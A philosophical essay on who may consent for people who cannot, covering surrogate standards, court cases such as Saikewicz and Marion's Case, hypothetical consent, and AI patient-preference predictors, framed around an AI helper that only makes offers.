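Most people would say that a mother may decide for her daughter because she knows and loves her. According to *In Defence of the Best Interest Standard* (Pringle, 2025), parents normally decide about a child's treatment because they are likely to care most about the child and so to choose better than anyone else. This reason gives a parent only as much authority as the facts support. If the mother has never met the girl and a grandmother brought her up, the same reason favours the grandmother.

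One person also has to make the final decision. If any kind adult could answer for the child, a helper whom the mother refused could ask an aunt, then a neighbour, until somebody agreed. Choosing one person in advance prevents this, although it would work equally well if that person were the aunt rather than the mother.

Other arguments appeal to the family itself. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock wrote a much-cited book about proxies, *Deciding for Others* (1989). According to *In Defence of the Best Interest Standard*, they argued that parents may, within limits, raise children by their own values, and that a family needs some freedom from oversight for its members to be close. Pringle finds these arguments inadequate and argues instead that parents are the most likely to choose well.

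The argument from closeness seems stronger than that, because the child benefits too. Parents who had to clear every decision with an official would probably be worse parents. Quist (2019), in *Pediatric Decision Making*, quotes Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who also base parents' rights on children's interests. But they do not expect parents to pursue those interests single-mindedly, since parents have other duties and lives of their own.

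It is less clear whether the mother's stake in the decision gives her a claim to make it. *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates* (Brock 1996) examines this argument for adult patients. After the patient, the family usually has the most to gain or lose. If that is why a daughter decides for her father with dementia, she may presumably consider the effect on herself when deciding whether he should live with her. But a competent man may ignore his family's convenience when he chooses his treatment, and Brock doubts that he should lose that freedom when he loses capacity. He thinks the argument may matter more for young children and others who have never been able to form settled wishes. This is uncomfortable because they are also the people least able to complain when someone sacrifices their interests.

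### Chosen agents and guardians

The unconscious stranger may have signed a form that names his sister as his proxy. Brock compares the form to a will, in which a person uses his authority over his own affairs by passing it to someone else. The sister then has a right to decide for him, which other people have a duty to respect. Because he chose her, she comes closer than any other kind of proxy to giving his own consent.

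A patient is entitled to choose his proxy even if he chooses badly or hurts someone by his choice. Brock mentions a man who appointed his cousin, a lawyer, and hurt his wife of 35 years, who had expected him to choose her. But a chosen proxy should have less freedom to make bad decisions than the patient would have had, because it is harder to tell whether the patient would have made them.

Most people never appoint an agent to decide for them. New York's Family Health Care Decisions Act of 2010 ranks the people who may decide instead, from a court-appointed guardian through the spouse and other relatives to a close friend. Rabbi David Bleich, who dissented from the task force that proposed the law, argued that a relative's decision does not extend the patient's autonomy the way a chosen agent's does. He was right about the source of the authority, because a brother the patient never appointed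 cannot claim to act on the patient's instructions. The brother may still know the patient well enough to be the best person to ask.

A guardian may not know the patient. Her authority comes from the court that appointed her, and people have some obligation to respect lawful appointments. As Brock notes, this does not explain why a court should appoint one person over another or how the guardian should decide.

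### What the proxy should ask

Brock's encyclopedia entry *Surrogate Decision-Making* sets out the usual order of standards:

1. If the patient left instructions that cover the decision, follow them.
2. If not, use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able.
3. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, choose what is in his best interests.

Written instructions are often too vague to guide treatment. A man who refuses "extraordinary measures" if he is terminally ill has not said whether he wants antibiotics. The decision is still his, so under substituted judgment his sister should ask what he would want, not what she would want in his place. She may dread hospitals while he does not mind them. Relatives often guess wrongly, but doctors do no better. When there is no evidence of what the patient would want, the third standard usually means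 choosing what most reasonable people would choose.

This order extends the priority of autonomy over beneficence to people who have lost capacity. Even *Who defines good and bad?*, which addresses palliative care in Eastern cultures where families play a large part, recommends a similar order. Under its proposal, relatives must strictly follow the patient's instructions and, if there are none, consider his past words and values as well as his interests.

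The order can give a troubling answer. Brock imagines a man with dementia who no longer recognises his family but enjoys watching television. He once said he would want no life-sustaining treatment in this state, and now he needs antibiotics for pneumonia. Following his instructions would mean letting him die, even though the antibiotics would serve his present interests. Brock reports no consensus on such cases.

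The five-year-old has left no instructions and has never been able to make a decision of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox view applies only the best interests standard to people like her. The standard can still be applied differently to different people. If an adult with a lifelong intellectual disability cannot follow a medical explanation but loves to paint, her proxy should think hard about a drug that makes her hands shake. The proxy would be taking her point of view seriously, but would not be carrying out a choice she had made or would have made.

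### What Joseph Saikewicz would have wanted

The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts tried to apply substituted judgment to someone who had never had capacity. In April 1976, doctors diagnosed 67-year-old Joseph Saikewicz with acute leukaemia. According to *Is 'substituted judgment' a valid legal concept?*, he had lived in state institutions since 1923, had a mental age of about two years and eight months, and could not communicate in words. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a remission lasting between two and thirteen months, or perhaps longer, but it had many unpleasant side effects.

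A probate judge decided that Saikewicz would be better off without the treatment. The higher court upheld the decision that July, and he died in September of pneumonia, a complication of the leukaemia. In its 1977 opinion, the court rejected a best interests test and held that judges should instead use substituted judgment to work out what an incompetent person would choose.

The judge's decision may have been right. With treatment, Saikewicz might have gained a few months and spent much of them sick from drugs whose purpose nobody could explain to him. But this is a judgement about his welfare, and the court's test presented it as his own choice. A competent Saikewicz would have had a different life and different wishes, which nobody could have known.

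Calling a decision the patient's own can do harm, because the decision then seems to need less defence. *Matter of McKnight*, another Massachusetts case, describes a 1987 settlement that dealt with using substituted judgment to authorise "aversive procedures" on an institution's clients. Such procedures use something unpleasant to discourage unwanted behaviour. Some clients might have chosen this if they had been competent, but a proxy who wants to punish someone should have to show that the punishment is good for him.

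### Guiding a proxy and overruling one

Buchanan and Brock distinguish guidance principles, which cover how a proxy such as the mother should choose, from intervention principles, which cover when others may take the decision away from her. They think best interests is often a good guide for a proxy but would be "wholly inappropriate" as a test for removing one.

Suppose two hospitals can cure the girl, and the slightly better one is three hours away. Her mother has a baby at home and picks the nearer one. She has not done what is best for her daughter, but hardly anyone would want a court to take over. Pringle recounts a smaller example from the paediatrician Douglas Diekema, who says that taking his children in the car when he gets his morning coffee is not in their best interests, because the car might crash. According to *Harm is all you need?*, Diekema accepts best interests as a guide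 but would overrule parents only on the basis of harm.

Pringle thinks the distinction does not hold. He regards a proxy as a fiduciary, someone who holds a power only for another person's benefit. The mother therefore has authority only to choose what she believes is best for her daughter. If she chooses the nearer hospital for the baby's sake, she has misused that authority, and the state may in principle step in. She may consider the baby only as far as doing so helps her daughter.

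Even if Pringle is right about what the mother owes her daughter, that doesn't mean someone else should decide whenever the mother falls short. A judge may know the child less well and make a worse choice. Quist adds that challenging parents' decisions can damage the trust between them and their child. People break promises every day without giving a court good reason to run their affairs, so it makes sense to hold a proxy to a higher standard than anyone is prepared to enforce.

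The distinction also limits what a helper may do. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?* argues that interfering with a parent's harmful choice is legitimate only if it involves a court, child-protection agency or other government body. A helper who thinks the mother is making a terrible mistake may argue with her or report her, but may not make the decision for her.

### Marion's Case

Parents do not have the authority to make some decisions for their children, even if they decide carefully. "Marion" was a 14-year-old Australian girl with intellectual disabilities, severe deafness and epilepsy. Her parents asked the Family Court to authorise the removal of her womb and ovaries, which would have made her infertile and prevented many of the hormonal effects of adulthood. They argued that sterilisation was not significantly different from other major decisions parents make, and that they could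 lawfully consent to it themselves.

In 1992 the High Court of Australia held, by four votes to three, that parents could consent to ordinary medical treatment for their child but not to an operation whose main purpose was to sterilise her. A court had to decide whether such an operation was in the child's best interests, and the High Court left that decision about Marion, the girl in the case, to the Family Court.

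One can accept this rule without thinking that Marion's parents were selfish. Looking after a girl with severe disabilities is hard, and an operation like this one might make it easier whether or not it helped her. The operation is also permanent, and parents in that position may be unable to tell how much they are thinking of themselves, so it is reasonable to ask someone who has nothing to gain.

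A judge who authorises the operation is also a proxy, so an agent offering it would have to put the offer to the court. The delay would matter little for sterilisation but could be fatal for the five-year-old.

### When there is nobody to ask

The stranger may have no relatives or friends whom anyone can find. Hospital staff often make routine decisions for such patients. *Surrogate Decision-Making* reports that some hospitals let staff make serious decisions after consulting a senior doctor or an ethics committee, while others ask a court to appoint someone to make them. The New York task force recommended bioethics committees within institutions, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Book Review* of its report.

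Arnold Relman, then editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, objected strongly to using the courts. He read the Saikewicz decision as requiring a judge for every life-or-death decision about an incompetent patient, and warned that this would needlessly prolong many people's suffering. He preferred to leave such decisions to the family and the doctors. That works less well for a patient who has no family, because the doctors who offer a treatment may also be the ones who decide whether to accept it.

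Officials can have the same problem. Women with intellectual disabilities sued the District of Columbia, alleging that its officials had consented to abortions for two of them and elective eye surgery for a third. The third woman's mother was her court-appointed advocate, but according to the lawsuit nobody had consulted her. In 2007 a federal appeals court upheld a newer law that requires officials to follow the wishes of people who once had capacity, if those wishes can be determined, and to act on a good-faith belief about the best interests of people who never had it. This is clearer than the Massachusetts test, but good faith is not much protection if the people proposing the surgery also approve it.

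Excluding someone who knows the patient can be a mistake too. *Dialysis decisions concerning cognitively impaired adults* describes doctors who stopped a man's brother from acting as his proxy, although the man had said he wanted his brother to do it. The doctors later regretted this and concluded that the brother would have been a better choice than a group of strangers.

The helper should not choose the proxy. A very capable helper might be able to predict how each of twenty possible guardians would answer. If it could also pick the guardian, it could get consent to almost anything without lying to or pressuring anyone. The patient, the law or a court should choose, preferably before anyone knows what the offer will be.

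### Paying a parent to say yes

Suppose the five-year-old's cure now takes three months at a distant clinic. On an invented scale, the cure is worth 10 to her, while the travel, lost wages and strain are a loss of 12 to her mother. The mother cares about her daughter's good exactly as much as her own, so she counts a net loss of 2 and refuses. If the helper adds a payment worth 3, the mother counts a net gain of 1 and accepts.

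Real parents face choices like this. In *Moral challenges and understanding of clinical ethics in Tanzanian hospitals*, a doctor describes parents who took a sick child off oxygen and went home against medical advice. The mother seemed not to want to leave, but the father was paying. If someone had offered to cover the bill, it would have been strange to object to the offer.

However, the same payment would also persuade the mother to agree to something bad for the girl. Suppose the helper wants to try a drug that would do the girl 2 points of harm and her mother none. The mother would refuse without payment but accept for a payment of 3.

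| Offer | Value to child | Cost to mother | Payment | Mother's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure, unpaid | +10 | 12 | 0 | −2 |
| Cure, paid | +10 | 12 | 3 | +1 |
| Harmful drug, unpaid | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmful drug, paid | −2 | 0 | 3 | +1 |

In both cases the mother has the authority to consent and does so, and her total is the same, so the helper can no longer tell from her answer whether the offer is good for her daughter.

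More generally, let *b* be the value of the offer to the child, *c* its cost to the parent, *p* the payment, and *w* the weight the parent gives to the child's good compared with her own. She accepts if *wb* − *c* + *p* > 0. A mother who cares half as much about her daughter as about herself would need more than 7 to accept the cure. But a payment of 8 would also persuade her to accept any procedure that cost her nothing and did her daughter less than 16 points of harm. The less a parent cares about her child, the more the helper has to pay her to accept the cure, and the more harm to the child she would accept for the same payment.

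Much of the danger goes away if the helper may cover the parent's costs but pay nothing beyond them. If *p* is never more than *c*, a parent who gives the child any weight accepts only if *b* is positive. The helper could still pay 3 towards the cure, because it costs the mother 12, but could pay nothing for the harmful drug, because that costs her nothing.

This limit works only if the mother judges the effects on her daughter correctly and does not inflate her expenses. It also fails if she gains from the procedure itself. *Born to donate* discusses "saviour siblings", children conceived partly to donate tissue to a sick brother or sister. The donation may be only umbilical cord blood, but it may be bone marrow. Parents who consent to taking marrow from one child hope to save another, and that hope is a far stronger motive than a payment of 3. Covering their expenses would not make their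 answer reliable, so someone else should decide whether the donor is bearing too much.

A parent can have mixed motives and still be fit to decide for a child. Brock would remove a proxy for failing to give the patient's needs due weight, not merely for having interests that conflict with them. That is sensible, since almost every parent has such interests. But a helper who pays the mother more than her costs creates an avoidable conflict.

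### What an honest offer may contain

The helper should tell the mother, in terms she can follow, what the injection is likely to do, what could go wrong, what the alternatives are, and what will probably happen if she refuses. *Conflict in intensive care units* cites a study in which 19 per cent of proxies had a poor understanding of intensive care, and nearly half knew little about the care their own patient was receiving. A helper that understands medicine far better than the mother does should check what she has understood before accepting her consent.

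It should also tell her what it stands to gain, and offer to cover the same costs for every family from the start. If it offers money only to parents who refuse, parents who would gladly have accepted will learn to refuse first. It should not tie the injection to things the family needs for other reasons, such as help with the rent. A mother about to lose her home may agree to almost anything on her daughter's behalf if the rent comes with it.

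A gift to the child herself is harder to rule out. If the helper offered the harmful drug together with a college fund worth 3 to the girl, she would be better off overall, much as Unlucky was when the gold broke his arm. But the drug would still harm her, and the helper could offer her the fund without it.

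## The view that it is enough that they would agree

A sister who asks what the unconscious stranger would have chosen is already relying on a choice he has not made. On the fourth view, the helper may do the same without her. If the stranger would accept the injection were he awake, the helper may give it, whether or not the stranger has a sister. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning that the person has not agreed but would agree under stated conditions.

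The conditions under which someone would agree can be close to the facts or very far from them. The stranger would only have to be awake, the five-year-old would have to grow up, and the fox would have to become an animal that can understand an offer.

### Agreement that comes later

In his 1972 essay "Paternalism", the philosopher Gerald Dworkin justified parents' control over their children by what the children will come to welcome, even if they hate it now. A parent who makes a child take her medicine is betting that she will one day see the point of it.

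John Rawls gave a related account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which derives principles of justice from an imagined agreement among people who do not know their own place in society. Knowing that they might turn out to be children, or might lose their reason in an accident, these people would authorise others to act for them whenever they could not look after themselves. A guardian should follow the person's settled preferences if she knows them. Otherwise, she should secure what Rawls called primary goods, such as liberty, opportunity and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. She must also be able to argue that the person will accept her decision once his reason develops or returns.

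Both accounts allow the helper to cure the five-year-old. They also seem to allow the memory drug, since the helper could bet that the child will be as pleased with it as most people are.

An intervention can produce the gratitude that later seems to justify it. If a third syringe contained a drug that made people content with whatever had happened to them, the girl would thank the helper for injecting her all her life. Ordinary upbringing can have a similar but milder effect. Parents who make their daughter practise the violin may raise a woman who loves music and is glad they did. If they had kept her away from music for religious reasons, she might have been glad of that instead, so her gratitude would not show which upbringing was better.

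Rawls argued that a person's later agreement is not enough to justify deciding for them. He imagined two people of sound mind with different religious beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards, but it would still be wrong to put them through it. He therefore also required that the person's reason really be absent or failing, and that the guardian follow the person's lasting aims or secure primary goods for them. These conditions protect adults fairly well but do less for a five-year-old, who has few lasting aims yet.

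A better test is to consider the different women she might become. Whether she ends up devout or irreligious, a farmer or an engineer, she will almost certainly be glad that she did not die of a disease at five. But only the woman who had taken the contentment drug would be sure to be grateful for it. Gratitude is better evidence when it does not depend on how the intervention changed her values. The helper should also consider the patients who die, because if a risky treatment kills one child in ten and delights the rest, every survivor will be grateful.

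### An agreement nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Even if someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before she learned what it was worth, nobody has a right to take it from her for $100 on Wednesday.

Enoch (2017) applies the same point to consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. Consent is a power, and a power changes nothing until someone uses it. Telling the stranger that he would have agreed seems no better than telling a thirsty man that there would have been water if things had been different.

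There is a second objection, which Enoch sets out in steps, using a blood transfusion for an unconscious patient:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
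4. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as the fourth step and rejects the fifth. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but a biologist explaining what the substance does in a cell may need to know only that it is soluble. Similarly, the patient might have accepted blood because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in all of these cases, and only because she would have said yes, then her hypothetical consent does help justify the treatment.

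This reply works if we only have to imagine the patient awake or better informed. It works much less well if we have to imagine her rational, because asking what a rational person would accept comes close to asking what there is good reason to do.

Enoch's positive case compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse it because of her faith, and the other is a man terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but is unsure about the Christian Scientist. The man regards his fear as an affliction and may wish he could get rid of it. The woman's faith is part of who she takes herself to be, so treating her against it is a kind of assault on her self. This difference would remain even if she were perfectly happy about the transfusion afterwards, so later feelings cannot explain it. That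 counts against basing the justification entirely on later agreement, as Gerald Dworkin's account of parents does.

Enoch concludes that actual consent protects what he calls nonalienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the last say. If Enoch's daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she does not threaten any of his deep commitments, but whether to salt his dinner is still his decision. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect nonalienation too, but it cannot protect sovereignty, because the person has not actually made the decision.

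This division is useful for an offers-only agent. A competent adult who is awake has the last say about her own body, so the helper must ask her even if it can predict her answer perfectly. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. The stranger cannot exercise his last say while unconscious, so the helper should look for evidence of his deep commitments. A card in his wallet refusing the injection on religious grounds is strong evidence of such a commitment, but a note in his medical records that he faints at the sight of needles is not.

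The danger is that the helper decides which of his wishes are deep. A helper who wanted to treat him could attribute almost any inconvenient wish to fear. Enoch leaves politics aside, but notes that people might not want a state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. They have at least as much reason to worry about a powerful AI that did so.

### Which version of the person to ask

Enoch also considers a Christian Scientist whose faith is sincere but whose will is weak. If he were awake and close to death, he would give in and ask for blood, despite his deep commitment to refusing it. Enoch admits he does not know whether the doctor should follow the commitment or the hypothetical consent. In this case the man would have both on the same afternoon, but in cases of dementia they can be twenty years apart.

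In 1991 a medical student called Andrew Firlik described his visits to Margo, a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read mystery novels without getting any further in them and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked what her carers should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document saying that if she developed Alzheimer's, she should not be treated for any other life-threatening illness. The same question applies to Brock's patient with pneumonia, who liked watching television.

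Dworkin thought that the document should count as Margo's decision. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes as the person believes it should. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but when she could, she decided how she wanted it to end, and she has made no competent decision since then to replace that one. Dworkin accepted that people might be unable to refuse medical help to someone who was conscious and not rejecting it, but he held that treating Margo would violate her autonomy.

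In a 1995 article, "Dworkin on Dementia", the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that many people take things as they come rather than planning their lives as a whole, so it is odd to let a plan outweigh everything Margo now enjoys. People who sign such documents may know little about dementia and expect it to be much worse than it turns out to be for them. By the time they could learn otherwise, they can no longer change the document. Dresser also asked why the earlier woman should have authority over the later one if dementia has destroyed most of what connected them. In her view, carers should attend to the patient in front of them, who can still benefit from treatment.

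Her point about information seems the strongest. A competent patient's refusal can bind doctors even if he has misunderstood the facts, but he is still refusing, whereas Margo is not refusing anything. But a woman who nursed her own mother through a cheerful dementia might know what to expect and still refuse treatment in advance, because she thinks years of dependence would spoil the life she has led. Dworkin's argument has much more force in her case, and her directive is harder to set aside.

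Imagining that Margo recovers her old abilities does not settle the matter, because her answer largely depends on the conditions we choose to imagine. If she recovered them for an hour, she would probably confirm the document, since the imagined cure would bring back the woman who wrote it. But if she kept her present tastes and only came to understand the question, she would probably take the antibiotics.

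Helpers may not have to imagine as much about what some patients would agree to. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even when they need help to act on what they value. A patient who insists on being useful to researchers, for instance, is expressing more than a passing desire. If Margo still cares about something in that way, a helper should find out what it is before considering what her earlier self would have wanted.

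### Those with no earlier self

A baby has never had commitments for anyone to respect. The helper can ask what the baby would want as an adult, but she could become many different adults. The same difficulty arose with Joseph Saikewicz.

Nearly all of the baby's possible adult selves would agree that she should be cured of a fatal disease. But they would agree because the disease would kill her, and that is already a good reason to cure her. Enoch replied to the second objection that a patient's deep commitments are her own, whatever they are, and that the doctor respects her by following them. A baby has no such commitments, so the objection succeeds in her case, and her hypothetical consent is only a way of thinking about what is good for her.

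The boldest attempt to extend the idea to animals comes from work on artificial intelligence. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should pursue "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agreed. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that the wishes of all sentient beings should be included. An AI that consulted only humans would protect animals only as far as humans, after reflection, turned out to care about them. Moret compares this to consulting only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the machine. Relying on the men to be considerate would be reckless, even if they turned out to be.

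Under this proposal, the AI would build a detailed model of each animal's mind without altering the animal itself. It would work out how the model's preferences would change if the model knew more and could reason better, then act on the resulting preferences. Moret thinks that if this is possible in principle with human minds, it should be possible with simpler ones.

One objection is that predators might turn out to want violent things. Moret answers that their victims' wishes would count too, and that the desire to escape terrible suffering is probably the strongest desire.

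A harder objection to answer is that there may be no fact about what an animal would want after so much improvement. Moret admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would look like. A squirrel that could talk, plan and read medical journals might want to protect other squirrels, or might lose interest in them. The result could depend on which abilities the AI added first and what it taught the model along the way. Humans face some of this uncertainty too, and Moret points out that they cannot work out their own extrapolated wishes either. But Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people's wishes in the way they would want, and people have some views about which changes would improve their judgement and which would merely change it. A squirrel has no such views, so someone else has to choose which changes to make and in what order.

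The desire to avoid suffering would probably survive any plausible way of making the fox cleverer. But the sick fox already wants its pain to stop, so the helper can learn this without imagining a cleverer fox. The helper can be fairly certain what a cleverer fox would want only where the fox's present desires already show it, and in other cases there may be no answer.

Moret also describes a version of the gratitude problem. If an AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy them all, and count that as success. Moret would avoid this by having the AI consult only the beings that exist when it acts, and add new ones once they come into existence. The AI then could not count the approval of minds it had not yet made, although existing beings could still want it to make them.

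Even so, Moret does not conclude that anyone should build this system. If an AI meant to care about digital minds had a small mistake in it, it might create enormous numbers of them and overlook their suffering. People who wanted only humans to count might also resist, and the backlash could leave animals worse off.

### How often people guess right

For adults who once had capacity, there is usually a fact about what they wanted, so we can ask how well others predict it. Most people leave no written instructions, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), a review of the arguments for and against computer prediction.

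David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of human proxies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). In these studies, researchers described imaginary illnesses to competent people and asked which treatments they would want, and separately asked each person's proxy to guess the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, the proxies guessed correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Proxies the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand did not improve the guesses.

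*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes proxies as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh, since a coin toss would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question. But proxies did no better than a very simple rule that Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The rule, based on surveys of the American public, predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and proxies were right in 78.4 per cent on the same scenarios.

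So a rule that used no information about the individual patient did as well as people who may have known him for decades. The comparison left out scenarios that the surveys did not cover. Shalowitz and his co-authors think the rest were easier than average, which would explain why the proxies did better than 68 per cent. The figures may also overstate how well proxies do, because they answered without the grief and exhaustion of a real emergency.

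In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted large surveys asking people about their circumstances, values, experiences and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use traits such as a patient's age, education and religion to estimate what that patient would probably choose.

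Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group. A devout man might reject a treatment for his own reasons, but the model would predict this correctly only because men like him tend to reject it. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor. It would adapt a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text, to an individual patient's writings and records. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

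Earp and colleagues report that Georg Starke, who had earlier been among the sceptics, and others built a similar prototype using somewhat different methods. Its accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, about the same as that of human proxies. Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. That study was not about medical decisions.

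The most direct test of a language model as a proxy is small. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train an agent running on GPT-4o, released in 2024. The agent then decided whether each of them would want resuscitation in five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing about what to do. The participants and the agent agreed 86.7 per cent of the time.

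This is encouraging, but it does not show that the agent is better than a husband or a sister. Fifteen people and five situations make at most 75 decisions, all about resuscitation. Some were probably easy, because most people want doctors to restart their heart if they have an infection that will clear up, and the simple survey rule would also have predicted that. Six of the 15 participants did have a practical reason to be interested, since they could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

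Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that personalised predictors add much. If a patient's emails say what he thought about life support, someone can read them, and they give more context than a model's summary. If they don't, the model's answer will reflect what people in general prefer, written to sound like him. The first point is too quick, because a doctor may have ten minutes to read forty years of messages. The second is a serious warning, since a family reading a fluent paragraph in their father's style may not realise that the preference it states did not come from him.

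### What accuracy can justify

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment: working out what the patient would have decided, and claiming that it is right to follow that decision. A more accurate predictor helps only with the first. If Dresser is right about Margo, even a perfect prediction of what the earlier Margo wanted would not mean her carers should withhold antibiotics.

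Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients the mistakes harm. If 78 of 100 unconscious patients would refuse a treatment and 22 would want it, a rule that always predicts refusal is right 78 times, but all 22 go without the treatment. Relatives who were also right 78 times might get treatment for some of those 22, but some patients who would have refused it would then be treated too.

The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would want treatment, *W* the harm of withholding it from someone who wants it, and *T* the harm of giving it to someone who does not. Treating does less expected harm if *pW* > (1 − *p*)*T*, that is, if *p* > *T*/(*W* + *T*). If wrongly letting someone die is four times as bad as wrongly treating him, a doctor should treat whenever *p* is above one in five, even if there is a 70 per cent chance that the patient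 would refuse. No predictor can establish that the ratio is four to one, and a patient with strong religious objections might put it at one to four.

Predictors can also pick up the habits of the institutions that supply their data. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those records might treat that mistrust as a preference. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a pilot study of language models in clinical settings, found that the models differ in the values they favour by default and in how much they respond to patients' stated wishes. If a patient has left no evidence of his wishes, the recommendation may therefore depend on which model the hospital uses.

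Researchers also cannot check a prediction about the patient who needs it. As Earp and colleagues point out, he cannot answer now, he may die, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed his mind. Researchers can therefore compare predictors only on people who can still answer. People also change their minds without falling ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict.

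Even so, accurate predictions are useful. If the stranger has no relatives and two treatments are equally good medically, using a predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time is better than following a doctor's habit. A predictor may also relieve a patient's sister who is afraid of guessing wrong, as long as she knows how often it fails and can overrule it.

These tools are probably best used before anyone loses capacity. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in advance whether they would rather have a relative or a predictor decide for them. More recently, Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that a personalised predictor could draft written instructions for the patient to correct and approve. An offers-only agent could offer either option to every competent adult. Those who accepted would have given actual consent, either to the instructions or to the way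 of deciding.

The five-year-old cannot approve a draft. Researchers also cannot test a predictor of her adult wishes against her own answer, because she has not formed one yet. However good its model of her is, the helper still has to work out what would be good for her.

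## The view that their good decides, with their own signs of willingness as a check

On the fifth view, if the helper has to work out what would be good for the five-year-old anyway, it may act on the answer. Consent protects the will of someone who can govern themselves. When a person cannot, the duty of beneficence applies directly, and the helper acts as a trustee for their good.

John Locke based parents' power over their children on the duty to look after them until they can reason for themselves. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may coerce an adult merely for her own good, but he excluded children and anyone else who still needs looking after. He thought others must protect these people from their own actions as well as from injury.

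This view permits more than the other four. The helper may cure the five-year-old, the stranger and the fox without pretending that any of them agreed. The helper may also use the second syringe on the child, if an excellent memory would really be good for her. It may give optional benefits to the woman with a profound lifelong disability without making her wait.

### Caring, cooperating and deferring

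Richard Ngo, a researcher in artificial intelligence, gives a reason for treating people who can answer differently from those who cannot. In *Moral strategies at different capability levels* (2022), he distinguishes three ways of being altruistic towards someone:

- caring about her welfare, meaning how good her life is by the helper's standards;
- caring about her agency, meaning her ability to achieve goals that she sets herself;
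- deferring to her, meaning doing what she wants because she wants it.

Ngo thinks respect for agency suits people of roughly equal ability, deference suits a trustworthy leader who is much more capable than oneself, and caring about welfare suits infants, animals and future people. This last group is hard to cooperate with or defer to, because their thinking may be much simpler than the helper's, and the helper may even get to choose their goals. For example, a dog that keeps running into traffic needs someone to hold its lead.

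One reader objected that future people do not belong on this list. The reader argued that many people dread a future in which machines keep humans blissful and powerless, so they must want their descendants to be free as well as happy. Ngo replied that a helper who cared mainly about satisfying preferences could create only people who wanted grass to be green, a problem like the one Moret saw with digital minds. The reader answered that a helper who cared mainly about happiness could create people whom green grass makes ecstatic. That seems a fair reply, since someone who can design the beneficiaries can easily achieve either aim. Ngo's idea of welfare includes some agency, so caring for an infant in his sense includes helping her grow into someone who can run her own life.

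Ngo also warns that caring only about welfare causes conflict between equals. The person being helped may have a different idea of what is good for her, and she cannot fully trust the helper's motives. A child or a fox has the same grounds for complaint, but is much less able to act on them.

### Who can tell a trustee to stop

The main objection to the view is that if the five-year-old's good decides the matter and the helper judges what her good is, she has no way to stop the helper. A competent adult can stop the helper by refusing, even for a bad reason.

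People who govern others for the good of the governed tend to decide both who needs governing and whether it is going well. Mill's exception for children shows the danger, because he extended it to whole societies that he considered immature. He accepted despotism over "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it, and he spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

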